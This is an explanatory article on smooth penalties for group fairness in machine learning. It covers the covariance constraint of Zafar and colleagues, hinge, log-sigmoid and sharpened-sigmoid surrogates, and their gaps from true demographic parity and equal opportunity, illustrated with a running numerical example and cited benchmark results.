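# Covariance, Rényi Correlation and HSIC Penalties for Group Fairness: What the Approximations Lose and Why Results Depend on Tuning and Model

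## What do these penalties replace, and why is a replacement needed?

Group fairness research in machine learning compares how a model treats groups of people on average. The model is usually a classifier, which sorts cases into classes, such as loan applicants a bank accepts and those it rejects. Researchers call the group label (sex, ethnicity, age band) the sensitive attribute, and a group fairness metric is a difference between groups in some rate of decisions. To shrink that difference, developers can alter the training data, correct the finished model's decisions, or change the training itself.

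Covariance, Rényi correlation and Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) penalties each add a term to the training objective that rises with the statistical dependence between the model's output and the sensitive attribute. Covariance measures linear dependence, Rényi correlation measures the strongest correlation that any transformation of the two variables can produce, and HSIC measures dependence using similarities between pairs of examples. These penalties replace group fairness metrics, which change in steps and so give gradient-based training no useful gradient.

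### From score to decision

A binary classifier turns a person's features x into a decision in steps. It first computes a score f(x), also called a logit, which can be any real number. A sigmoid function then squeezes the score into a predicted probability between 0 and 1:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f(x)))

The hard decision D is the final yes or no, with D = 1 if f(x) > 0 and D = 0 otherwise. A score of zero corresponds to a probability of 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 on the probability gives the same decisions. Using zero loses no generality because, as *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) points out, the model's intercept can absorb any other fixed threshold.

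A hypothetical population with two equally sized groups, A and B, shows how much probabilities and decisions can differ.

| | Share of the group | Score | Predicted probability | Hard decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in A | 100% | −0.41 | 0.40 | reject |
| Upper part of B | 40% | 1.73 | 0.85 | accept |
| Lower part of B | 60% | −2.20 | 0.10 | reject |

The average probability in B is 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.40, the same as in A, but the classifier accepts nobody in A and 40% of B.

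### The fairness metrics

Demographic parity asks for equal acceptance rates. Writing S for the sensitive attribute, the demographic parity gap is

|P(D = 1 | S = A) − P(D = 1 | S = B)|

and in the example it is 0.40. A college that wants a diverse intake might choose this standard, to borrow an illustration from Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*. A bank might not. If one group repays less often, the bank will lend to it less often, and a more natural demand is that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group. That is equal opportunity. With Y for the true label (Y = 1 for someone who repays), its gap is

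|P(D = 1 | Y = 1, S = A) − P(D = 1 | Y = 1, S = B)|

Equalised odds also makes this comparison among people with Y = 0, so it requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups.

Suppose the probabilities in the example are accurate, so that, for instance, 85% of the upper part of B would repay. Then 40% of each group would repay. The classifier accepts 85% of the repayers in B (0.34 out of 0.40) and none in A, so the equal opportunity gap is 0.85. It also accepts 10% of the non-repayers in B (0.06 out of 0.60) and none in A, so the false positive rate gap, the other gap in equalised odds, is 0.10.

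The conditional accuracy gap, or DCA, extends the idea to any number of classes and groups. Jung, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization*, compute it by taking, for each class y, the largest difference in accuracy between any two groups a and a′, and then averaging over the classes:

DCA = average over y of max |P(D = y | Y = y, S = a) − P(D = y | Y = y, S = a′)|

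where D now stands for the class that the model picks. With two classes, accuracy among the positives is the true positive rate, and accuracy among the negatives is one minus the false positive rate. DCA is then just the mean of the two equalised odds gaps, here (0.85 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.475. With three or more classes the two criteria separate, because equalised odds also covers how each group's errors spread over the wrong classes.

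These standards can conflict. del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2020), in *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning*, prove that a classifier whose decisions depend on the true label cannot satisfy both demographic parity and equalised odds when the label itself depends on the group. In the binary case the reason fits on a line. Under equalised odds the groups share one true positive rate (TPR) and one false positive rate (FPR), and the difference between their acceptance rates works out to

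(positive share in A − positive share in B) × (TPR − FPR)

This is zero only if the groups have the same share of positives or the decisions ignore the label. So a developer has to pick a metric first, and a penalty that does well on one metric may do badly on another for reasons unrelated to the penalty.

### Why training cannot use the metrics directly

All these metrics are built from the same piece, the step function 1[f(x) > 0], which equals 1 when the score is positive and 0 when it is not. On a training sample with n_A people in A and n_B in B, the signed demographic parity gap is

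(1/n_A) Σ 1[f(x) > 0] − (1/n_B) Σ 1[f(x) > 0]

with the first sum over A and the second over B. For equal opportunity the sums run only over people with positive labels, and DCA uses averages of the same kind within each class.

Gradient descent trains a model by asking, for each parameter, how the objective would change if the parameter moved a little. For a sum of steps the answer is almost always "not at all". Raise everyone in A from 0.40 to 0.45, or to 0.49, and the gap stays at 0.40, since nobody has crossed the threshold. Raise them to 0.51 and all of A is suddenly accepted, so that the gap becomes 0.60 in A's favour. Nothing along the way signalled that the jump was near. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, put it in general terms: constraints made of such rates are piecewise constant, with gradients of zero almost everywhere.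 (With infinitely many people spread smoothly over the scores, the acceptance rate would change smoothly too. A training set is finite, and its rate moves one person at a time.)

Accuracy has the same defect, so training usually minimises a smooth loss, such as the logarithmic loss, instead of the number of errors. The logarithmic loss, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error count, so a low loss guarantees a low error rate. A fairness gap, however, is a difference between two averages, and Jung and colleagues note that replacing each average with an upper bound does not give an upper bound on the difference. A small value of the smooth version therefore does not guarantee a small gap.

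### Why measures of dependence can serve

Demographic parity holds when the acceptance rate is the same in every group. Knowing a person's group then doesn't help predict the decision, so D and S are statistically independent. Equalised odds requires the same independence among people with the same true label. There are many statistical measures of how far two variables are from independent, and several of them are smooth. In *Rényi Fair Inference*, Baharlouei, Nouiehed and colleagues (2019) list mutual information, Pearson correlation (covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1) and HSIC among the measures that earlier researchers had used as penalties, and add Rényi correlation.

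The metric concerns the hard decision, but training needs a gradient, so it has to measure the dependence of S on the score or the predicted probability instead. If the score is fully independent of the group, the decision is too, because it is a function of the score. But two groups can have equal acceptance rates and quite different scores, so full independence of the score is a stricter condition than parity. Weaker conditions may not guarantee parity at all. Shi and colleagues state that equal mean scores do not imply equal decision rates, and in the example the groups have equal mean probabilities but a gap of 0.40 in decision rates. A surrogate, meaning any smooth quantity that training uses in place of the metric, can therefore be too strict or too weak. Cotter and colleagues warn that optimising with relaxed constraints may either over-constrain the model or leave the original constraint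 unmet.

### The training objective

With a penalty chosen, training minimises

loss(θ) + λ × penalty(θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters and the loss measures prediction error. The penalty strength λ is a number, zero or larger, that the developer sets. At λ = 0 the model trains as usual, and a larger λ accepts more prediction error in exchange for a smaller penalty. For equalised odds the developer computes the penalty separately among people with each true label.

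The alternative to a penalty is a constraint, such as "the gap may not exceed five percentage points". Cotter and colleagues prefer constraints because a constraint means the same thing whatever else is in the objective, while the weight λ on a penalty has no meaning of its own and the practitioner has to search for it. A penalty is also soft, so unless λ is very large, the best trade-off will usually leave the penalty above zero, even when training goes perfectly.

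Jung and colleagues compared penalties of this kind on five public datasets that are widely used in the field. Two are tables of personal records. Adult covers about 45,000 people, grouped by sex, and the task is to predict whether their income exceeds $50,000. COMPAS covers about 5,000 criminal defendants, grouped by ethnicity, and the task is to predict whether they reoffend. Two others are image collections. CelebA has about 200,000 celebrity photographs, grouped by gender, to classify by whether the person has blond hair, and UTKFace has over 20,000 faces from four ethnic groups to sort into three age bands. The fifth, CivilComments, has 450,000 online comments, grouped by the ethnicity they mention, to classify as toxic or harmless.

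Adult also shows why a fairness figure means little on its own. About 75% of its people have a negative label, so a model that predicts a negative label for everyone gets about 75% accuracy and a DCA of zero. Jung and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy, which weights every combination of group and label equally.

### Three ways to end up unfair

A model trained with a fairness penalty can still make unequal decisions for any of three reasons, and a fix for one may not help with the others.

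The penalty may have the wrong form. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, isolate this error by replacing the step with a smooth function φ of the score and subtracting one version of the gap from the other on the same data. The surrogate gap that results is

average over A of (1[f > 0] − φ(f)) − average over B of (1[f > 0] − φ(f))

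Let φ be the sigmoid, so that φ(f) is the predicted probability. In the example, the first average is 0 − 0.40 = −0.40 and the second is 0.4 × 0.15 − 0.6 × 0.10 = 0. Parity is perfect under the surrogate, but the true gap is 0.40 in B's favour, all of it due to the surrogate gap. More data or a better optimiser would not help. On some datasets the discrepancies in the two groups will happen to cancel, but only the step function guarantees that they do.

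Estimating from a sample adds a separate error, because training uses a limited number of people, usually in small batches. A batch of 128 from the example contains about 64 people from B, and the share of them the classifier accepts will typically differ from the true 40% by about six percentage points. Finer groupings make this error larger. For example, CivilComments has ten combinations of ethnicity and label, and Jung and colleagues trained on it in batches of 24.

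The gap in average prediction between two groups can be zero in every batch but not in the pooled data. For example, if one batch has 90 people from A and 10 from B, with an average prediction of 0.2 in both groups, and another has 10 from A and 90 from B, with an average of 0.6 in both, then A averages 0.24 and B 0.56 over the two batches together. Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, bound this effect and show that it disappears when every batch has the same group proportions.

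A model that is fair on its training data may not be fair to new people. *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021) reported that fairness constraints on classical models often carry over to unseen data, but that large neural networks can fit their training data perfectly in every group, leaving no accuracy gap there to measure or correct. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) found fairness overfitting in neural networks on COMPAS, with gender as the sensitive attribute, and its size varied with the data and the training method.

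Finally, the optimiser may fail to find the minimum of the objective. Cotter and colleagues show that for non-convex models, such as neural networks, the usual method of Lagrange multipliers (which adjusts the weight on each constraint during training) may never settle and can swing between different solutions. Seven years later, *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reviewed four practical algorithms and concluded that none comes with guarantees for this problem. Both results concern constraints. A penalty with a fixed λ is easier to optimise, but training a deep network with one is not guaranteed to reach the best solution either.

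In small models this last source of error nearly disappears. Shi and colleagues show that when a classifier's score is linear in its coefficients, the covariance penalty is a convex quadratic, so adding it to a strongly convex loss leaves a single minimum. Any unfairness that remains at that minimum comes from the sample, a λ set too low, or the form of the penalty.

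## How does the covariance penalty work, and what does it miss?

The covariance penalty is the simplest of the three to compute, and for a linear model it is convex and therefore easy to optimise. With two groups, it compares only their average scores, and groups with equal averages can have very different acceptance rates.

### The constraint

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, proposed the measure for logistic regression and support vector machines, two classifiers that in their basic form separate the classes with a flat boundary. They were aiming at the "80% rule", a test of discriminatory impact that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supports. Under this rule, one group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the other's. In the running example the ratio is 0%, because the classifier accepts nobody in A.

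The ratio moves in steps, just as the demographic parity gap does, and it is non-convex in the model's parameters. Zafar and colleagues therefore replaced it with the covariance between group and score:

covariance = (1/N) Σ (sᵢ − s̄) f(xᵢ)

Here sᵢ is 1 for a person in B and 0 for a person in A, s̄ is the average of s (the share of people who are in B), and the sum runs over all N people. Training then minimises the usual loss subject to

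−c ≤ covariance ≤ c

where the developer picks the threshold c. As they point out, one can move the constraint into the objective, where its Lagrange multiplier acts as the penalty strength λ. So what follows applies to the constraint and the penalty alike.

For a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of the features, so the covariance is linear in the weights. The two inequalities that bound the covariance are then linear too, and the permitted weights lie between two parallel planes. This region is convex, so with a convex loss the constrained problem is convex, as is the penalised one.

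Another advantage is that the model needs the sensitive attribute only during training, so it never uses a person's group to decide their case. A developer can also reverse the problem, minimising the covariance while allowing the loss to rise by at most a chosen fraction. Zafar and colleagues offer this version for employers who can justify some disparity on business grounds but must keep it as small as possible.

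They describe f(x) as the signed distance to the boundary, but in a linear model they compute it as the raw score, which is the distance multiplied by the length of the weight vector. Halving all the weights and the intercept therefore halves the covariance without changing any decision, so a model can satisfy a loose threshold partly by making less confident predictions. Shrinking the weights this way doesn't help when the threshold c is 0.

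### What zero covariance guarantees

Let p be the share of people in B. Then sᵢ − s̄ equals 1 − p for everyone in B and −p for everyone in A, and the sum splits in two:

covariance = (1/N) × [(1 − p) × (sum of scores in B) − p × (sum of scores in A)]

The sum of scores in B is pN times B's mean score, and the sum in A is (1 − p)N times A's mean score. Substituting both gives

covariance = p(1 − p) × (mean score in B − mean score in A)

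Yao and colleagues derive the same result with groups coded as +1 and −1, which only doubles the constant. So a covariance of zero means only that the groups have equal mean scores.

The constant p(1 − p) makes no difference when the covariance is zero, but it changes the effect of a given threshold or penalty strength. It is 0.25 for two equal groups. It is about 0.046 in Bank Marketing, a dataset for predicting which of 41,188 bank clients take out a term deposit, where one age group has 39,210 people and the other has 1,978. A threshold of c = 0.01 therefore allows the mean scores to differ by 0.04 with equal groups and by 0.22 in Bank Marketing.

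A linear model shows how little the constraint takes from the data. Its difference in mean scores is the weight vector multiplied by the difference between the groups' average features. If people in B have on average two more units of income and one more unit of job tenure than people in A, zero covariance requires

2 × (weight on income) + 1 × (weight on tenure) = 0

so a model that rewards income has to count tenure against people. How the two features spread out within each group does not enter at all.

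With several groups, Zafar and colleagues use one covariance per group, with s marking membership of that group. Setting them all to zero makes every group's mean score equal to the overall mean. For a numeric sensitive attribute such as age, covariance measures only a linear relation. If the youngest and oldest clients get low scores and the middle-aged get high ones, the covariance with age can be zero even though the scores depend on age.

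### The running example

In the example, everyone in A has a score of −0.405. The mean score in B is

0.4 × 1.735 − 0.6 × 2.197 = −0.624

which is lower. The covariance is 0.25 × (−0.624 + 0.405) = −0.055, and on that reading the classifier favours A. Yet every person it accepts is in B.

A penalty on this covariance would push B's scores up relative to A's. Suppose training raises everyone's score in B by 0.219. The group means are then equal and the covariance is zero, but no decision has changed. The table starts from these scores and then moves everyone's score by the same amount.

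| | Score in A | Scores in B (upper 40%, lower 60%) | Covariance | Accepted in A | Accepted in B | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | −0.41 | 1.73, −2.20 | −0.055 | 0% | 40% | 0.40 |
| B raised by 0.219 | −0.41 | 1.95, −1.98 | 0 | 0% | 40% | 0.40 |
| Then everyone raised by 0.5 | 0.09 | 2.45, −1.48 | 0 | 100% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Or everyone lowered by 2.5 | −2.91 | −0.55, −4.48 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

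Adding 0.5 to every score leaves the covariance at zero but changes the disparity from 40 points in B's favour to 60 points in A's, with all of A and 40% of B accepted. Applying the same shift to the original classifier gives the same acceptance rates and leaves its covariance at −0.055.

Adding a constant b to every score leaves the covariance unchanged for any data, because it adds b × (1/N) Σ (sᵢ − s̄), and the deviations of s from its mean sum to zero. Lohaus and colleagues prove this for the constraint of Zafar and colleagues and for that of Donini and colleagues, which differs only by a constant factor. They also show it on a toy dataset, where they trained a linear classifier under the constraint and found that shifting its boundary sideways changed the true gap but not the relaxed fairness value.

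The intercept acts as the model's acceptance threshold, which largely determines who is accepted. The covariance penalty has no gradient with respect to the intercept, so the prediction loss alone sets it. If a developer trains a model to zero covariance and later raises or lowers the bank's threshold, the covariance stays at zero even if the gap between groups changes.

### Where the error comes from

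The surrogate gap formula of Yao and colleagues covers this penalty as the case φ(f) = f, in which the score itself stands in for the step. An accepted person with score f then contributes 1 − f to the error, and a rejected person contributes −f, which is their distance from the boundary. Only someone accepted at a score of exactly 1, or rejected at a score of exactly 0, contributes nothing. In the original classifier of the example,

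- the average contribution in A is 0.405
- the average contribution in B is 0.4 × (1 − 1.735) + 0.6 × 2.197 = 1.024

and the difference is −0.619. This is the entire distance between the surrogate, which puts A ahead by 0.219, and the true gap, which puts B ahead by 0.40.

A second way of writing the mean score shows what training can exploit:

mean score = (acceptance rate) × (average score of the accepted) − (rejection rate) × (average distance of the rejected)

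If everyone lies at the same distance from the decision boundary, a group's mean score depends only on its acceptance rate, so equal means imply equal rates. When distances vary, training can equalise the means without equalising the acceptance rates, either by raising the scores of people the model already accepts or by moving rejected people closer to the boundary but not across it. This is easier with a flexible model, which can change individual scores freely, than with a small linear one.

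In the first of two small datasets in *Fairness-aware Classification* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2019), a surrogate built from average signed distances is 0 while the true gap in acceptance rates is 0.25. Four people per group are enough to produce these numbers. If one group has scores of 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the other has 3, −1, −1 and −1, both means are zero, but the classifier accepts half of the first group and a quarter of the second. *On Convexity and Bounds of Fairness-aware Classification* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2019) presents the same line of work.

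In the second dataset, one group has scores of 1, 1, −1, −1 and the other has 2, 2, −1, −1. Half of each group is accepted, so the true gap is 0, but the mean scores are 0 and 0.5, so the surrogate is 0.5. This error reduces accuracy, because a strict covariance constraint would rule out a classifier that is already fair. It also contradicts a remark in the original paper, where Zafar and colleagues wrote that a classifier with equal acceptance rates will have a covariance close to zero, given enough training data. That is true if the scores have the same distribution in both groups, but not in general. If every score from the original classifier in the running example is lowered by 2, nobody is accepted and parity is perfect, but the covariance is still −0.055.

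### Large-margin points

A mean is sensitive to extreme values, and nothing limits how large a score can get. If B has a hundred people, raising one accepted person's score by 21.9 lifts the group's mean by 0.219, as much as raising all hundred scores by 0.219, but it doesn't change who is accepted.

Yao and colleagues call people with scores far from zero large-margin points. To measure how common they are, they trained logistic regression on Adult, COMPAS and Bank Marketing, once without a constraint and once with the covariance threshold at zero, and drew box plots of the scores on held-out data. They counted the points beyond the whiskers and found 7.61% in Adult, 5.12% in COMPAS and 0.82% in Bank Marketing. The model accepted nearly all of these people, so the scores have a long tail on the accepted side but not on the rejected side.

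The percentages depend on the box-plot convention for what counts as extreme. On their own they don't prove that the covariance misleads, because the effects would cancel if both groups had the same share of extreme scores. They do show that a large error is possible in two of the field's standard datasets. Yao and colleagues also report that others have noticed the problem. *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2019), the journal version of the original paper, has an example of covariance constraints doing badly when there are extreme scores.

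Widely spread scores also make the penalty noisy. If a surrogate stays between 0 and 1, the estimated gap stays between −1 and 1, which limits its variance. Yao and colleagues note that raw scores have no such limit. The running example is noisy even without outliers. In a batch with 64 people from B, the group's mean score has a standard error of about 0.24, slightly more than the difference of 0.219 that the penalty is supposed to detect. In roughly one batch in six, the covariance would have the opposite sign from the full population's, and the gradient would point the other way.

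When few points have large margins, covariance on the scores behaves much like covariance on the predicted probabilities, because the sigmoid is almost a straight line near zero. Yao and colleagues prove a bound to this effect. But even zero covariance on the probabilities doesn't ensure a small gap. The groups in the example have exactly equal average probabilities and a gap of 0.40.

### The variant for misclassified people

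Equalised odds requires computing the covariance separately for each true label. The constraint remains convex for linear models, but all the weaknesses described so far still apply.

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, took a different route. Their concern is "disparate mistreatment", meaning that a classifier makes mistakes about one group more often than about another. With the true label y coded as +1 or −1, they replace the score in the covariance by

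g = min(0, y × f(x))

The function g is zero for anyone the classifier gets right and minus the distance from the decision boundary for anyone it gets wrong. The method can target one kind of error, such as rejecting people who would repay, by setting g to zero for people with the other label. In the paper's experiments on synthetic and real data, the method avoided disparate mistreatment, often with a small loss of accuracy.

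The intercept does affect this version, because moving the boundary changes who is misclassified. But g still measures how wrong the classifier is about a person, while an error rate only counts whether it is wrong. Yao and colleagues prove that zero covariance here makes the groups' average error distances equal, and that this guarantees equal error rates if every distance is exactly 1, but real classifiers place people at different distances.

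Take the people in the running example who would repay. The classifier rejects all of them in A, at a distance of 0.405. In B it rejects 15% of them, at a distance of 2.197. The average error distances are

- A: 1.00 × 0.405 = 0.405
- B: 0.15 × 2.197 = 0.330

These differ by less than 0.08, while the true equal opportunity gap is 0.85. Raising everyone in A from −0.405 to −0.330 would make the covariance zero, but the classifier would still reject every repayer in A. This is possible because frequent near misses in one group can balance rare but confident mistakes in the other.

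The 2016 version also sums over the wrong people. Yao and colleagues point out that it uses the whole training set for every kind of error, when it should include only people with the relevant true label. This matters when the groups have different shares of each label. Suppose each group has 100 people, of whom 80 in A and 40 in B would not repay, and the classifier wrongly accepts eight from each group, all at the same distance from the decision boundary. The errors are equal when averaged over whole groups, but the false positive rates, which count only non-repayers, are 10% in A and 20% in B. According to Yao and colleagues, the 2019 journal version corrects this.

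The new constraint is also less convenient because it is convex-concave, meaning that it combines convex and concave pieces, and Lohaus and colleagues observe that solvers for such problems are not guaranteed to find the best solution. They also applied the kinked function min(0, f(x)) to demographic parity on their toy data and found that it follows the true gap more closely than the plain covariance does, though still not closely. It can do worse than the plain covariance in a particular case. In the running example, its average is −0.41 in A and −1.32 in B, so it also puts A ahead, and by more.

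### Attempts to add a guarantee

Donini and colleagues (2018) gave a condition under which the linear surrogate is close to the true gap, roughly that scores stay near +1 or −1 on average within each group. Lohaus and colleagues find this condition of little use. It is non-convex, so it is hard to enforce during training, and a developer who checks it on the finished model could compute the true gap instead.

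Wu and colleagues tried to bound the error from both sides. They limit the gap in each direction with a separate constraint, replacing the step function with a convex function in one and a concave function in the other. They derive how tight each constraint must be to keep the true gap within chosen limits. The problem remains convex, and in their experiments on real data the method produced fairer classifiers than earlier methods did.

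Lohaus and colleagues tested the bounds on their toy dataset with the functions Wu and colleagues had suggested. The constraints were so tight that no classifier satisfied both unless the permitted gap exceeded 1.13. A gap between two rates cannot exceed 1, so on that dataset the bounds could not guarantee any meaningful limit on the gap. This result comes from one dataset and one choice of functions, but it suggests that a guarantee based on surrogates this loose requires a constraint that no model can meet.

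### When the penalty works

How often groups with equal mean scores have different acceptance rates, as in the counterexamples above, depends on the shape of the score distributions. If the two groups' distributions differ only by a shift, as with normal distributions of equal spread, equal means make them identical, and the acceptance rates match at every threshold. If the spreads differ, the position of the threshold matters. Two normal distributions centred on the threshold both give 50% acceptance whatever their spreads, but if both are centred one unit below it, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the acceptance rates are 16% and 31%.

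Scores from a small linear model with many features may well be roughly bell-shaped, which probably explains why the original results looked good. Zafar and colleagues trained logistic regression and support vector machines on the Adult and Bank Marketing datasets with a series of covariance thresholds. On the training data, a lower covariance went with a higher ratio of acceptance rates, and zero covariance went with a ratio of 100%. On the test data, their method did slightly better than an earlier penalty for logistic regression on Adult and slightly worse on Bank Marketing, but the earlier penalty needed the sensitive attribute at decision time. They describe the link between covariance and the ratio as "only empirically observed" and say that it depends on the classifier and the dataset.

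In the same experiments, the models reached parity on Adult by accepting more women and fewer men. On Bank Marketing they did so only by rejecting younger and older clients whom the unconstrained model had accepted, because this reduced accuracy the least. Neither the covariance nor the demographic parity gap distinguishes between raising one group's acceptance rate and lowering the other's.

Yao and colleagues criticize the penalty but also found that it helps. With linear classifiers, it cut the average gap from 0.182 to 0.060 on Adult, from 0.192 to 0.037 on Bank Marketing and from 0.281 to 0.039 on COMPAS, while accuracy fell by two to three percentage points. On Bank Marketing, the standard deviation of the reduced gap across runs was 0.041, larger than its mean. Large-margin points are unlikely to be the main reason for this variation, since that dataset has the fewest and the other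 surrogates tested there were about as unstable. The twenty-to-one imbalance between the age groups is a more plausible cause.

Lohaus and colleagues got more mixed results when they required zero covariance on six datasets. The table gives their results for linear models, averaged over ten repetitions. The last column is the error of a classifier that makes the same prediction for everyone.

| Dataset | Gap, no constraint | Gap, zero covariance required | Error, no constraint | Error, zero covariance required | Error, same answer for all |
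|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census | 0.17 | 0.03 | 19% | 23% | 48% |
| COMPAS | 0.20 | 0.03 | 34% | 42% | 46% |
| Adult | 0.25 | 0.00 | 19% | 24% | 24% |
| Communities and Crime | 0.65 | 0.15 | 16% | 27% | 34% |
| German Credit | 0.05 | 0.07 | 25% | 25% | 29% |
| CelebA | 0.25 | 0.21 | 16% | 16% | 48% |

The results on the Dutch census data, where the task is to predict high or low income, are a clear success. German Credit had little disparity to remove and only 700 training examples. On Adult, the gap is zero because the model learned to give practically everyone the same answer, and the COMPAS model also lost most of its usefulness. Yao and colleagues got much better results on Adult, where accuracy stayed at 81%, but their set-up differed in several ways. Lohaus and colleagues required exactly zero covariance and left out education and capital gains, while Yao and colleagues used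 a penalty, which may leave some covariance in place.

The covariance constraint fails most clearly on CelebA, where the task was to predict from 38 labelled attributes whether a celebrity is smiling, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The constraint cut the relaxed fairness value on test data from 0.51 to 0.02, but the true gap only fell from 0.25 to 0.21. The method that Lohaus and colleagues propose, which checks the true gap during training, found a fair linear model with a gap of 0.02 and an error of 19%. That model's relaxed value was 0.42, so a strict covariance constraint would have ruled it out.

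## Does a closer imitation of the accept-or-reject step remove the error?

The covariance penalty uses the raw score in place of the accept-or-reject step function. Using a function of the score that is shaped more like the step reduces the error, sometimes by a lot, but doesn't remove it. Training can move people's scores into the narrow band where the imitation is still poor, and a function steep enough to make that band negligible leaves almost no gradient to train with.

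### Four curves in place of the step

Yao and colleagues compare the raw score with four other functions. For a score x, with σ for the sigmoid, they are

- the hinge, max(x + 1, 0)
- the log-sigmoid, −log σ(−x), which equals log(1 + eˣ)
- the sigmoid σ(x), which is the predicted probability
- the sharpened sigmoid σ(wx), where a larger w makes the curve steeper

The smoothed gap is the difference between the two groups' averages of one of these functions, and the penalty pushes it towards zero. The table shows this gap for the running example, as B minus A.

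| Function | Average in A | Average in B | Smoothed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step (the true metric) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Raw score (covariance) | −0.41 | −0.62 | −0.22 |
| Hinge | 0.59 | 1.09 | 0.50 |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| Sigmoid | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| σ(10x) | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The hinge and the log-sigmoid both flatten out for people the model confidently rejects, so the lower part of B no longer drags down the group's average. But neither has an upper limit. If the scores in the upper part of B rise from 1.73 to 5, no decision changes, yet the hinge gap grows to 1.81, which is impossible for a gap in acceptance rates. Either penalty can also overshoot. If training raises the score of everyone in A until the hinge gap is zero, that score reaches 0.09, and the classifier accepts all of A and 40% of B. With the log-sigmoid, the score reaches 0.24, with the same result.

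Unbounded surrogates can also make training diverge. Bendekgey and Sudderth (2021), in *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints*, analyse logistic regression with the signed smoothed gap added to the loss. If one group has more of some feature than the other, then as the weight on that feature grows, the prediction loss rises roughly in proportion, but the penalty term can fall in proportion too. Above a certain penalty strength, the penalty falls faster than the loss rises, and the objective decreases forever as the weight goes to infinity. In their toy dataset, a single outlier in the wrong group was enough to cause this when the surrogate was the raw score. For surrogates that flatten on the rejected side, such as the hinge and the log-sigmoid, they prove that an equal opportunity penalty cannot fail in this way below a certain strength. The sigmoid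 flattens on both sides, which bounds the penalty, so this failure cannot occur.

The choice between the hinge and its smooth counterpart, the logistic curve, mostly affects speed. Bendekgey and Sudderth found that training converged faster and more consistently with the logistic curve over five random splits of Adult and COMPAS. *Accelerated Prox-Level Methods for Unknown Piecewise-Smooth Optimization II* (2026), a paper on optimisation algorithms, uses both a log-sigmoid and a hinge in fairness constraints on COMPAS, and its solver converges at a linear rate only with the log-sigmoid.

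### Penalties on average predicted probabilities

With the sigmoid, the smoothed gap is the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities. *FAIRRET* (Buyl, Defrance and De Bie, 2024) presents a software library of penalties built on this principle. One kind divides each group's average probability by the overall average and penalises the ratio's distance from 1. The division stops a model from shrinking the penalty by lowering everybody's probability. Another kind finds the nearest set of probabilities that satisfies the fairness criterion and penalises the distance to it.

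These penalties are exact if a bank accepts each applicant at random, with the predicted probability as the chance of acceptance. It would then accept 40% of each group in the running example. Banks rarely do this, and Buyl and colleagues warn that real decisions may use a hard threshold instead.

Their main results cannot show how serious the danger is. They trained neural networks on four datasets with ten random seeds each, and the penalties reduced violations of demographic parity and equal opportunity with little loss in how well the models ranked people. But they computed the violations from the predicted probabilities too, and by that measure the running example is already perfectly fair. Troxell and colleagues' network layer has a similar gap between its guarantee and the final decisions. It handles constraints on average predictions, but they note that a constraint on the share of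 positive decisions would break the convexity the layer needs.

Buyl and colleagues also found that small batches inflate the penalty, sometimes because a batch contains nobody from one of the groups. With about 1,024 or more people per batch, the average penalty nearly matched its value on all 39,133 test cases, and they trained with 4,096 to be safe.

### Sharpening the sigmoid

Raising w makes σ(wx) approach the step. The last column of the next table gives the slope wσ(wx)(1 − σ(wx)) at A's score of −0.41. This slope is how fast one person's contribution changes with their score.

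| w | Average in A | Smoothed gap (true gap 0.40) | Slope at A's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.000000002 | 0.40 | 0.00000008 |

Moderate sharpening helps, since at w = 5 the measurement is more accurate and the slope is larger. With further sharpening the slope shrinks. At w = 50 the smoothed gap is correct to eight decimal places, but the slope is below one ten-millionth, so gradient descent would leave everyone in A where they are. Yao and colleagues and Buyl and colleagues both describe this tradeoff between accuracy and trainability.

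The error remains even at w = 10. The slopes in B are already below one millionth, so the penalty acts almost entirely on A and pushes its scores up. The smoothed gap reaches zero when σ(10x) = 0.40, at a score of −0.04, or a predicted probability of 0.49. That score is ten times closer to the decision boundary than in the original counterexample, but the classifier still rejects everyone in A, and the true gap is still 0.40.

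This works so well only because everyone in A has the same score. If A's scores were spread out, the penalty could hardly raise the group's average to 0.40 without pushing many people over the threshold. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), which smooths the step in the same way, states that the quality of the approximation depends linearly on the temperature, the inverse of the steepness. That fits the case where people are spread fairly evenly around the threshold, because halving the temperature then halves the share of people in the band where the curve is far from both 0 and 1. Neither argument applies if a flexible model bunches one group just below the threshold.

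A steepness value can also only be interpreted together with the scale it applies to. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* and *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) both smooth the step around a predicted probability of 0.5, not a score of zero. The second uses a steepness of 8 on COMPAS. Near the threshold, the probability changes by only a quarter of a unit per unit of score, so a multiplier of 8 on the probability is about as steep as w = 2 on the score. In the running example, this multiplier gives a smoothed gap of 0.09. Training can also undo the sharpening by shrinking the model's scores, which only the prediction loss discourages. For example, applying σ(10x) to scores a tenth of the size gives the same result as applying σ(x) to the original scores.

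### How large can the remaining error be?

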